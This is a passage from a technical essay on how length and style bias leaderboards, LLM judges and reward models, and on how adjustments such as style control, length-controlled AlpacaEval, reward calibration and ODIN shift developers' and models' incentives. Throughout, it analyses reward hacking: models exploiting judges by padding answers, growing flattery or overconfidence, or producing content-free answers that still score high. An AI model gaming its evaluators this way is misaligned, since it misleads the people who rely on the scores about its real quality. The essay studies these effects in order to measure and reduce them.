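The length coefficient comes mostly from variation within each model's own answers, but the regression also uses it to correct for differences in usual length between models. If an analyst added a separate term for each model's average length, raising its coefficient and lowering the strengths of the long-winded models to match would leave every predicted probability the same. The votes therefore contain no information about the between-model slope, however many there are, so an analyst cannot use them to check whether the correction is appropriate.

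Applying the within-model slope is risky because length may vary among one model's answers for different reasons than average length varies between models. Suppose a model writes more when it is unsure, so that κ is −0.2. If γ is 0.3, the fitted coefficient is only 0.1. If a developer then trains another model to write one standard deviation more on everything, its extra length is unrelated to uncertainty, and raters' bias raises its score by the full 0.3. The adjustment removes only 0.1, leaving the model about 35 points too high. If answers instead tend to be better where a model writes more, the slope is too steep, and the adjustment takes more from a merely long-winded model than it gained from its length.

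The studies already mentioned suggest that within-model and between-model slopes can differ. In JudgeBench, correct and incorrect answers from the same model had almost identical average lengths. In the study based on a normative framework, training that aimed for more context and fewer oversimplifications also more than doubled the length of answers. The tasks were too different for a clean comparison of the two slopes, but an analyst who measured the within-model slope would have learned little about the between-model one.

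### "The same answer, only shorter"

So far, γ has stood for the effect of changing length and nothing else, but it may not be possible to change length alone. An editor can shorten an answer by cutting examples, qualifications, pleasantries or repetition, and raters may react differently to each. A regression coefficient averages over whatever mixture of these differences appears in the models' answers.

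Cho and colleagues' results illustrate the difficulty. Asking for concise or efficient replies made them shorter, and each kind was longer than the neutral reply less than 21% of the time. But an AI judge found the concise replies more helpful than the neutral ones only 23% of the time, compared with 34% for the efficient replies. For expertise, the figures were 26% and 38%. The judge was a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, so the percentages might differ with human readers.

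When Cho and colleagues told Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, its replies beat the neutral ones on expertise 71% of the time, up from 28% when it was told only to be concise. But they beat the neutral ones on concision only 48% of the time, down from 81%. In cases like this there is no single γ for the coefficient to overstate or understate, so an analyst has to specify what kind of shortening the adjusted rating is meant to reflect.

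### Rewriting experiments

An experimenter can try to measure γ directly by changing the style of an answer and keeping its content. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, do this for reward models. They define the effect of a feature as the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

R is the reward for an answer to prompt X, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the answer that differ only in one style feature, for example a long one and a short one. A naive estimate of the effect of length is the average reward of the long answers in a dataset minus that of the short ones. This estimate also includes the effect of everything else that differs between long and short answers.

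Reber and colleagues instead told GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else", but it also made other changes, such as fixing typos. They had it rewrite each answer twice, for example from short to long and back to short, and compared the two rewritten versions. Since GPT-4o had tidied both, the effect of the tidying should cancel.

In one example from Reber and colleagues, a short, carelessly typed answer about first-person shooter games received a reward of 0.117. The longer rewrite received 0.155, an apparent gain of 0.038 from length. But when GPT-4o shortened the rewrite, the reward was still 0.147. The two rewrites differ by about 0.007, so most of the apparent gain came from tidying the text, not lengthening it. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from this dataset of forum explanations. Across the eight, the average estimated effect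 of greater length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show why a second rewrite is needed to separate the effect of length from that of tidying.

The cancellation assumes that GPT-4o makes the same kinds of incidental changes whether it lengthens or shortens an answer, and that the effect of those changes on the reward does not depend on the answer's length. To test the method, Reber and colleagues put typos into film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should have almost no effect on its reward, but the naive and single-rewrite estimates showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, which grew with the number of typos. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

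On leading reward models, the naive estimates for length were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in these models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. If so, κ and δλ in the formula would account for most of the association, and subtracting all of it would over-correct heavily. The result doesn't transfer directly to Chatbot Arena, whose regression compares two answers to the same prompt and includes the models' identities, which should remove some of the confounding in the naive estimate. The study also used reward models rather than human raters, and their scores may differ from people's judgements.

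Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people double-rewritten pairs, 100 for each of five features, and took the majority of three judgments on each pair. They then compared the correlation between each feature and people's choices in these pairs with the same correlation in 2,500 ordinary preference pairs. The correlation in the rewritten pairs was about the same for length, substantially higher for list formatting and lower for jargon.

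This suggests, with some caveats, that an observational coefficient would be roughly right for length, too small for lists and too large for jargon. Different people judged the two sets, and a correlation depends on how much the feature varies. Bharadwaj and colleagues also point out that a feature may be easier to notice when it is the main difference between two answers. The rewriting sometimes changed the content as well. Their example of a longer sentence about the benefits of exercise adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a reference to cortisol, so it contains more information and more jargon than the original.

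*JudgmentBench* reports a more drastic trial with lawyers. In the original comparisons, the better document was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, which made it impossible to separate length from quality. Yang and colleagues then had the same AI model rewrite the weaker documents, aiming to make each one longer than the better document by the same amount it had been shorter. Twelve lawyers made 300 judgments on pairs they had already seen in their original form. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 41).

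If length helped the better document before and hurt it by the same amount afterwards, it accounts for 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, and everything else accounts for 7.0. On the rating scale, the same calculation gives about 97 points for length and 53 for the rest. The split is imprecise, and the share left after removing length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. It also doesn't isolate γ, because the model wrote new documents instead of padding the old ones. Yang and colleagues note that the longer versions may contain more useful analysis, and an adjustment that subtracted all 97 points would also remove the credit for that analysis.

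## What it still pays a developer to do after adjustment

A developer planning its next model only needs to know how the published score would change if the model's answers became longer or warmer, not how much of a style coefficient reflects raters' taste. As before, the model's lead in log-odds is q + γz + δw, where q is its advantage in quality, and γz and δw are the true effects of a listed feature z and an unlisted feature w.

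### The reward for one more unit of style

The raw rating estimates this whole sum, so another unit of z raises it by γ and another unit of w raises it by δ. The adjusted rating subtracts the fitted coefficient c for each unit of z:

$$\text{adjusted rating} = q + (\gamma - c)z + \delta w$$

The reward for z is now γ − c, and the reward for w is still δ. This assumes c is constant, which is reasonable for one developer because the regression estimates c from everyone's votes and a single new model hardly changes it.

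Let z be length and w be warmth, with coefficients γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.4. Making responses one standard deviation longer adds 52 points to the raw rating but nothing to a perfectly adjusted one, where c = γ. Making them one standard deviation warmer adds 69 points to both ratings.

If c is smaller than γ, some of the reward for padding remains. If c is larger, the developer can gain by shortening answers, even where the length helps the reader. Suppose γ = 0.15 and c = 0.25, and adding worked examples would lengthen every answer by one standard deviation and improve its quality by 0.06. Voters like both the examples and the length, so the raw rating rises by 0.21, or 36 points. The adjustment subtracts 0.25, so the adjusted rating falls by 0.04, or 7 points. A developer whose model already writes such examples would gain 7 points by removing them. With these values, an addition raises the adjusted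 rating only if it improves quality by more than 0.10 per standard deviation of length.

Some developers have been well placed to respond to these rewards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an undisclosed Chatbot Arena policy that let a small group of companies test many variants of a model in private and release only the best performer. A company can respond to the rewards this way without knowing γ or δ, or even intending to game anything. If two variants are equally good and one is warmer, the warmer one will probably score higher and be released.

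There is also some evidence that developers improve where their scores are weak. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model developers as dividing investment among several capabilities to win more battles. They also examine Arena's ratings in categories such as coding and creative writing from March 2024 to September 2026. Among 12 developers with enough releases, each additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in that category at the next release. Raman and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the leaderboard caused the improvement. The categories are also kinds of task rather than styles, so the evidence for gaming is indirect.

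### Adding the cost of effort

Changing a model's style takes work, so the rewards alone don't determine what a developer will do. Let z and w now be the amounts of each feature that the developer deliberately adds, starting from zero, and suppose that adding them costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z^2 + w^2) + s\,z\,w$$

in the same units as the rating. The squared terms make each further unit more expensive than the last. The number s, between −1 and 1, describes how the two efforts interact. If s is positive, work on one feature makes the other more expensive, as when the same small team has to do both. If s is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper, as when a single round of training on votes produces answers that are both longer and warmer. Economists call the two cases substitutes and complements.

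Write a for the reward per unit of z, which is γ under raw scoring and γ − c under adjusted scoring. The developer keeps adding each feature until the next bit costs as much as it earns:

$$a = z + s\,w, \qquad \delta = w + s\,z$$

Solving these two equations gives

$$z = \frac{a - s\delta}{1 - s^2}, \qquad w = \frac{\delta - s a}{1 - s^2}$$

If the formula gives a negative z, the developer adds none of the listed feature and chooses w = δ. The table uses γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.4 again, and assumes a perfect adjustment. Its last column shows how much style adds to the published score. That amount is γz + δw if the score is the raw rating and δw if it is the adjusted rating.

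| s | Scoring | z | w | Style inflation in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Raw | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.173 (30 points) |
| 0.5 | Adjusted | 0 | 0.40 | 0.160 (28 points) |
| 0 | Raw | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.250 (43 points) |
| 0 | Adjusted | 0 | 0.40 | 0.160 (28 points) |
| −0.5 | Raw | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.493 (86 points) |
| −0.5 | Adjusted | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.213 (37 points) |

With s = 0.5, the adjustment completely stops the developer from padding, yet style inflation falls by only 8%. An analyst who tried the adjustment on the existing models would have expected a 23% fall, from 0.173 to 0.133, since length contributes 0.04 and those models can't change. The actual fall is smaller because the developer puts more work into warmth, which has become easier to add, and recovers two thirds of what the adjustment took away.

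With s = 0, the adjustment removes the whole benefit of length, and the developer adds just as much warmth as before. With s = −0.5, adding length makes warmth easier to add. The developer adds less length after adjustment, so warmth falls from 0.73 to 0.53. The developer still adds some length because it helps with warmth, although length has no direct benefit.

The claim that adjustment pushes gaming into unlisted features is therefore true only when s is positive. Developers still benefit from using unlisted features whatever the value of s, and in each of the three adjusted cases the developer continues to add warmth.

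There is little direct evidence about s for language models. Cho and colleagues found that asking a model for an outgoing reply usually made the reply longer, which suggests that increasing warmth and length together can take little extra effort. But a developer with a fixed budget for preference data may have to choose which trait to work on. The sign of s could easily differ between pairs of features or between developers.

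The calculation also assumes that neither effort can go below zero. This is questionable for length, since a developer can train a model to write less than it otherwise would. If s stays at 0.5 when z is negative, so that terseness makes warmth easier to produce, the best choice after adjustment is z = −0.27 and w = 0.53. Style then adds 0.213 to the adjusted rating, more than the 0.173 it added to the raw one. This is an extreme case, but it shows that adjustment may not reduce style inflation even when γ is estimated perfectly.

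### When some of the work goes unrewarded

The role of s is an old subject in the economics of employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. The school can offer a bonus for test results. If the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

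$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school gains from a little more of each kind of teaching. The C's are second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort, with C₁₂ corresponding to s. The teacher's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the random variation in test results. With the cost function used above and a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the formula reduces to B₁ − sB₂. If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, the best bonus is half the value of the tested skills when s = 0.5, and one and a half times their value when s = −0.5.

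The result assumes that pay is a linear function of measured performance and that the random variation is normally distributed. On a leaderboard, unlike in a school, raters reward the unlisted feature and the analyst would prefer that they didn't. But the same mechanism applies. As Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for a task that competes with it. Length competes with warmth whenever s is positive, so an adjustment that reduces the reward for length can encourage warmth.

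Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that offering no bonus can be best. In their example, a customer can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's attention to detail. A fixed fee is the best linear contract, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, if the builder's cost depends only on total effort, the builder will do some work without a bonus, and the job is worthless without attention to detail. Factual accuracy that voters don't check is a little like attention to detail. The comparison is loose because a leaderboard has no fixed fee to offer, but it could make small leads matter less, perhaps by publishing broad tiers.

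Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI models. They prove that a model which responds to its evaluation will put too little effort into aspects of quality that the evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. They describe this as a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that developers can correct. They assume the AI has a fixed budget of effort, so more work on one aspect always means less on the others. This assumption builds in the substitution that a positive s represents, and the claim that the problem is "inevitable" depends on it.

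A well-known result about incomplete objectives rests on much the same assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world the person values. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but all of them draw on shared resources. The machine optimises its objective as far as it can, and if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, so it would not have finished optimising.

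Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The sum of the four squares can't exceed 100. If the objective includes only the first two and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of those two and nothing on the others, a total of 14.1. An even split would give 5 on each, or 20 in total. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large exactly when the achievable states that reach any given level of total value form a closed and bounded set, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Style features have limited ranges, so unlimited losses are less of a concern on a leaderboard.

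This theorem gives no reason to expect warmth to fall after style adjustment. Warmth is not one of the covariates, but it remains in the developer's objective because votes reward it and the adjusted rating keeps those votes. A perfect adjustment removes length from the objective, and in the table length goes to zero when s is 0.5 or 0. When s is −0.5, length stays at 0.27 because cutting it no longer frees resources for warmth. The attributes most at risk are those that readers value but voters fail to notice, because neither the raw nor the adjusted rating rewards them.

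### How much weight to put on a score that people can game

An analyst could accept that some gaming will continue and ask how heavily anyone should rely on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this question with a general model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In one application, a search engine ranks websites by their text and other data. Websites differ in true quality and in their talent for manipulating the data, and they manipulate more when the engine gives the data more weight.

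In their worked example, quality and talent for manipulation vary equally and are uncorrelated. An engine that studied websites before they began to manipulate would choose a weight of 1. After the websites responded, it would rerun the regression and lower the weight, and it could repeat this until the weight settled at 0.68. But the engine would judge more accurately if it committed in advance to 0.59. With the variance of quality set at 1, their formula gives a mean squared error of 0.29 at a weight of 0.59, 0.32 at 0.68 and 1.00 at 1, which is no better than ignoring the data.

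A weight of 0.68 already fits the data that websites are producing, so a small cut barely worsens the fit. The cut also gives websites less reason to manipulate, which makes the data more informative, and this gain is larger than the loss of fit. Keeping the weight at 0.59 takes some discipline, because a new regression on the more reliable data would give 0.74, and using that weight would bring the manipulation back.

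A leaderboard can't get this benefit by shrinking every rating in the same proportion, because the ranking would stay the same. The result is more useful to someone who combines votes with other evidence. Frankel and Kartik suggest that the data easiest to manipulate should have their weight reduced the most. A buyer with both vote ratings and secret test results should therefore give the votes less weight than a regression on existing models would give them, if the votes are easier to game than the tests.

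The result depends on linear rules, on a designer who can commit to a weight and cares only about accuracy, and on manipulation that produces nothing of value. It can reverse if the designer also values the talent for manipulation. In the worked example, it reverses when that talent makes up more than about 0.38 of what the designer wants to measure and quality makes up the rest. This could apply to some style work, since readers may value a developer's skill at clear layout.

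In this model, manipulation makes the data less informative only because some websites are better at it than others. The same is true of a ranking, since warmth that every model shares doesn't change the order. Adjustment can distort the ranking further when developers are good at different kinds of style. Suppose two developers have equally good models and s = 0. The first needs four times as much effort to add warmth as the table assumes, and the second needs four times as much to add length. Under raw scoring, style adds 23 points to the first model and 32 to the second, a gap of 9. Perfect adjustment for length reduces these figures to 7 and 28, so total inflation falls but the gap rises to 21. Raman and colleagues found that some developers have lasting strengths and weaknesses across Arena's categories, such as Cohere's relative strength in creative writing, so similar differences in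 style would not be surprising.

### When adjustment does reduce gaming

Adjustment is much more effective if raters respond only weakly to the features it omits. Suppose δ is 0.1 instead of 0.4, with s = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. Under raw scoring, the developer works only on length, which adds 0.09 to the rating. After a perfect adjustment, it works on warmth instead, which adds 0.01. The developer now games the unlisted feature, as the critics predict, but nearly 90% of the inflation has gone. LMSYS's finding that length mattered far more than the other features it measured partly supports this defence, but it doesn't show how strongly raters respond to features that LMSYS did not measure.

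It also helps if the unlisted features are hard to produce. With δ still at 0.4 and s at 0.5, replacing w² in the cost with 4w² lowers style inflation under perfect adjustment from 0.107 to 0.040, a reduction of more than 60%. A developer can easily count and trim words, but giving a model a consistently appealing manner may be harder. This advantage could shrink as training methods improve.

Some of the effort that leaves a listed feature may also go into quality. Suppose quality is a third kind of effort, worth 0.4 per unit to the developer, and every pair of efforts has s = 0.5. Under raw scoring, the developer puts 0.05 into length and 0.25 each into warmth and quality. Perfect adjustment for length raises warmth and quality to 0.27 each. The gain in quality is small here, but an analyst who looked only at warmth would miss it.

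Unlisted features may also be tied to listed ones. If warmer answers are usually longer, c includes part of the effect of warmth, as the formula c = γ + κ + δλ showed. Assume that length brings no improvement in quality, so κ = 0, and that each unit of added warmth brings τ units of length. The reward for warmth in the adjusted rating is then

$$\delta + (\gamma - c)\tau = \delta(1 - \lambda\tau)$$

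If a new model's warmth and length are related as they are in the existing votes, λτ is the square of the correlation between them. Adjustment then removes 25% of the reward for warmth when the correlation is 0.5, and 81% when it is 0.9. Wang and Huang similarly conclude that an imperfect correlation between unmeasured and measured aspects of quality weakens the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

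This protection also penalises a model that writes at length without being warm, because the adjustment deducts points for warmth the model doesn't have. If length and warmth have a correlation of 0.5, δ = 0.4 and both features are standardised, the model loses 35 points per standard deviation of length. A developer can also easily avoid the adjustment by training its model to be warmer without writing more, which gains it the full δ.

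## Correcting automatic judges and reward models for length

The strongest evidence that adjustment can reduce gaming of a listed feature comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. The tested model and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. For each pair of answers, the judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The tested model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

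AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length, because people showed similar biases in the data they had examined. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) write in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the lack of a correction became a problem once the benchmark was a public leaderboard, because AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

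### AlpacaEval at equal length

Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They began by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$\ln\frac{P(m\text{ wins})}{P(b\text{ wins})} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x$$

The θ's are the strengths of the tested model m and the baseline b, the ℓ's are the lengths of their answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The ψ's let the difficulty d of instruction x affect the two models differently. The tanh function flattens out as the difference in length grows, so the first standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76 to its value and the second adds only 0.20.

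The second step sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions, which gives the length-controlled win rate. The baseline still scores 50% against itself after this correction.

AlpacaEval gives each model its own length coefficient φ, whereas Chatbot Arena's style control uses one coefficient for all models. Separate coefficients can account for a judge that rewards length more in one model's answers than in another's, but each must be estimated from a single model's answers. As *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, this requires both long and short answers from every model, and AlpacaEval doesn't check that it has them.

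Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling the same models either to be as concise as possible while including all the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. A good measure of a model should not depend much on this instruction.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise | Raw win rate, verbose | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
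| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 percentage points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. The improvement was smaller for the other two models. Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by switching from concise to verbose answers, compared with 15 before. In log-odds, the correction removed about 78% of the gap for GPT-4 Turbo and 42% for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a model trying to be concise can leave out something useful.

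Controlling for length also raised the judge's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for a real difference was moderate (p = 0.07). This suggests that the judge's bias towards length was stronger than the voters'. It doesn't show that the correction removed a bias that people share, because Chatbot Arena's own ranking was still unadjusted at the time.

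*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a later comparison with Arena's rankings from August 2024, which covered more models. Length control raised the correlation with the raw Arena ranking from 0.944 to 0.953, and with a length-adjusted Arena ranking from 0.917 to 0.969. The second increase is weaker evidence of accuracy than its size suggests, because two rankings that both start with a length bias can become more alike when analysts subtract the estimated effect of length from both, even if they subtract too much.

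### Exploiting the correction

AlpacaEval's leaderboard contains some indirect evidence about incentives. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally rose after the correction, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained on preference feedback. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. The models could also have become wordy because the feedback favoured long answers, even if no developer was trying to score well on AlpacaEval.

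Dubois and colleagues also attacked their own metric. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. In the resulting set, poor quality and short length almost always went together. The regression therefore attributed the poor quality to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. In the notation used earlier, the attack makes κ very large, so the correction raises the win rate more than the answers' quality justifies.

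When the regression had no protection, the attack raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes bad results first to the model's weakness. This reduced the attacked score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models that did not use the attack. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates on prompts where the answer is longer and on those where it is shorter, was much easier to attack: its score rose by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression with the penalty.

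Researchers later obtained high length-controlled win rates with answers that had no useful content. With the correction, padding raises the win rate much less, but developers can still exploit the judge's other weaknesses.

### Subtracting length from a reward

It is usually hard to observe how developers respond to a leaderboard. The response to a reward model is much easier to observe, because researchers can train a language model to raise the corrected score and then examine its answers.

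Huang and colleagues start from a reward model that has already scored a large set of answers. They assume that each reward is the sum of the answer's true value and a bias that depends only on its length. To estimate the bias at a given length, they fit a local regression, which gives more weight to answers of similar length and less to answers that fit the curve badly. Write r for the original reward of an answer, and r̂(ℓ) for the reward that the curve predicts at its length. The corrected difference between answers 1 and 2 is

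$$\Delta^{*} = (r_1 - r_2) - \big[\hat r(\ell_1) - \hat r(\ell_2)\big]$$

For example, suppose a long answer scores 1.7 and a short one scores 1.6, and the curve gives 1.5 at the long answer's length and 1.2 at the short one's. The long answer leads by 0.1 before the correction and trails by 0.2 after it.

The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, which amounts to setting κ to zero. When this assumption fails, Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the estimated bias, but the analyst then has to decide how much to subtract.

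Across 33 reward models, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.209, partly because the penalty made some models prefer short answers. Calibration combined with a length penalty raised the models' accuracy by an average of 3.1 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model chooses the better of two answers. Calibrating for Markdown features instead of length raised accuracy by about 1.9 points.

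Huang and colleagues then used the rewards to train two language models. Each model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, and training favoured the answer with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. These are the results with one of the two reward models they tried:

| Model and reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | Average on eight other benchmarks |
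|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 23.9 | 1,967 | 62.69 |
| Original reward | 41.8 | 2,404 | 60.45 |
| Length penalty | 50.0 | 1,989 | 61.75 |
| Calibrated reward | 51.4 | 1,867 | 61.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 47.0 | 1,521 | 63.69 |
| Original reward | 62.8 | 2,365 | 58.88 |
| Length penalty | 67.5 | 1,491 | 60.52 |
| Calibrated reward | 69.5 | 1,798 | 60.79 |

The results are good evidence about calibration's effect on length. Training on the original reward made Gemma's answers 55% longer. With the calibrated reward, the increase was 18%, and Llama's answers became slightly shorter than before training. Both models also had higher length-controlled win rates with the calibrated reward than with the original.

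The last column, which covers tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, is less encouraging. Training on the original reward lowered Llama's score by 2.2 points, and calibration recovered about two thirds of this. For Gemma, it recovered only 40% of a 4.8-point loss. Length doesn't account for the whole decline, but the rest isn't necessarily due to gaming the reward. Huang and colleagues suggest that Gemma lost more because its training used a larger learning rate. Their main results do not include the models' warmth, confidence or flattery after training, so we can't tell from them whether any increased.

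### Scoring length and quality separately

Another approach builds the correction into the reward model. Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, or "heads", that use the same internal representation of the answer. The sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred. An extra training term pushes the length head's score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality head's score not to. With ρ for correlation, L for length, and r with a superscript for each head's score, this term is

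$$\big|\rho(r^{Q}, L)\big| - \rho(r^{L}, L)$$

and training makes it as small as possible. Another term keeps the two heads from using the same features. When the reward model is ready, the researchers discard the length head and train a language model on the quality head alone.

The quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy in predicting human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The small loss is surprising because people preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on those pairs and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer.

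These figures also imply that the quality head still chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. This can happen even when the correlation with length is near zero, because ODIN measures that correlation across a batch of answers to many prompts, while a comparison involves two answers to one prompt. Some of the tendency to choose longer answers may be justified, since they may often have been better.

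Training with ODIN nevertheless gave better results. Its designers trained Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, with many different settings and compared the best score at each average length. With GPT-4 as the judge, ODIN did better than the ordinary reward model at all average lengths of 210 tokens or more, even when the ordinary model had a length penalty. In a small study, eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers to answers of similar length from the alternative. These comparisons are more convincing than a win rate alone because they do not depend on estimating a length coefficient.

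*ODIN* leaves other kinds of reward hacking to future work. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes this as a general limitation of such methods, which mostly address a single bias that researchers have to identify first.

### What judges prefer and what people prefer

Evidence from automatic judges applies to human voters only if both have similar preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with their double-rewritten pairs, in which one answer has more of a single feature. The features were length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They compared people's choices with those of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

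The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and the rate varied a lot between features. The models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so disagreement was only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, it was over 50%. The five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

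Language-model judges preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people and a similar rate for reward models. A length-controlled win rate from such a judge could therefore rise because a model had become more flattering, even if human readers were indifferent. This is a reason for caution about the gains in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Gaming of an automatic judge is also imperfect evidence about gaming of people, who may respond less to one feature and more to another.

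Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by retraining them. They took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected. The retrained model learned to rank the preferred answer above this new version. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

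It rose for the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before retraining, the models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so training them to penalize both moved them further from human preferences. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, so an analyst who looked only at those would have missed both the improvements and the overcorrections. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so their results show how the correction changes the reward models' preferences but not how a language model would exploit the corrected rewards.

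### Other features after a length correction

Few experiments train a model on a length-corrected reward and then measure what else changed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 30 published works on correcting preference-based training. They found none that reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it to another feature or overcorrected.

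In the most direct experiment, they also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 reward units per 100 tokens. They repeated each run with four random seeds. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

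Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that the model shortened its answers by leaving out expressions of doubt. Short answers also give a small model less room to work out a fact before stating it. Either way, the correction made the answers worse in a way that measuring length would not reveal. But this penalty was not a fitted coefficient, and it may have subtracted more than the reward model had been adding for length. A well-estimated correction could have a smaller side effect.

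A standard result about this kind of training gives some idea of when to expect such side effects. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength β. The best possible trained model then produces each answer y to prompt x with probability

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where r is the reward. Suppose that length z and an unlisted feature w are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. If the reward is az + δw, the average value of w after training is

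$$\bar w = \frac{\delta + \rho a}{\beta}$$

Correcting for length reduces a, which increases w if the correlation ρ between the two features is negative and decreases w if ρ is positive. With δ = 0.4 and β = 1, lowering a from 0.3 to 0 raises w from 0.25 to 0.40 when ρ is −0.5 and lowers it from 0.55 to 0.40 when ρ is 0.5. The correlation plays the same role as s in the earlier cost formula, but with the opposite sign.

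Confident answers are plausibly shorter, because they contain fewer qualifications. In that case ρ is negative, and the formula predicts the increase in confidence that Lamparth and colleagues observed. An excessive penalty would strengthen the effect. With ρ = −0.5 again, a = −0.3 gives w = 0.55. Cho and colleagues found that outgoing replies tend to be longer, so a correction for length should instead make the trained model somewhat less outgoing. This prediction comes from a simplified model, and an experiment that measured tone after training could test it.

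Many aspects of style may be only weakly related to length. *HARVE* (2026) describes a method for finding and removing internal patterns that lead reward models to overrate bad answers. The method found a general style pattern whose correlation with the difference in token count averaged only 0.20. With ρ = 0.2 and the same rewards, correcting for length would reduce w only from 0.46 to 0.40, so most of the gain in that kind of style would remain.

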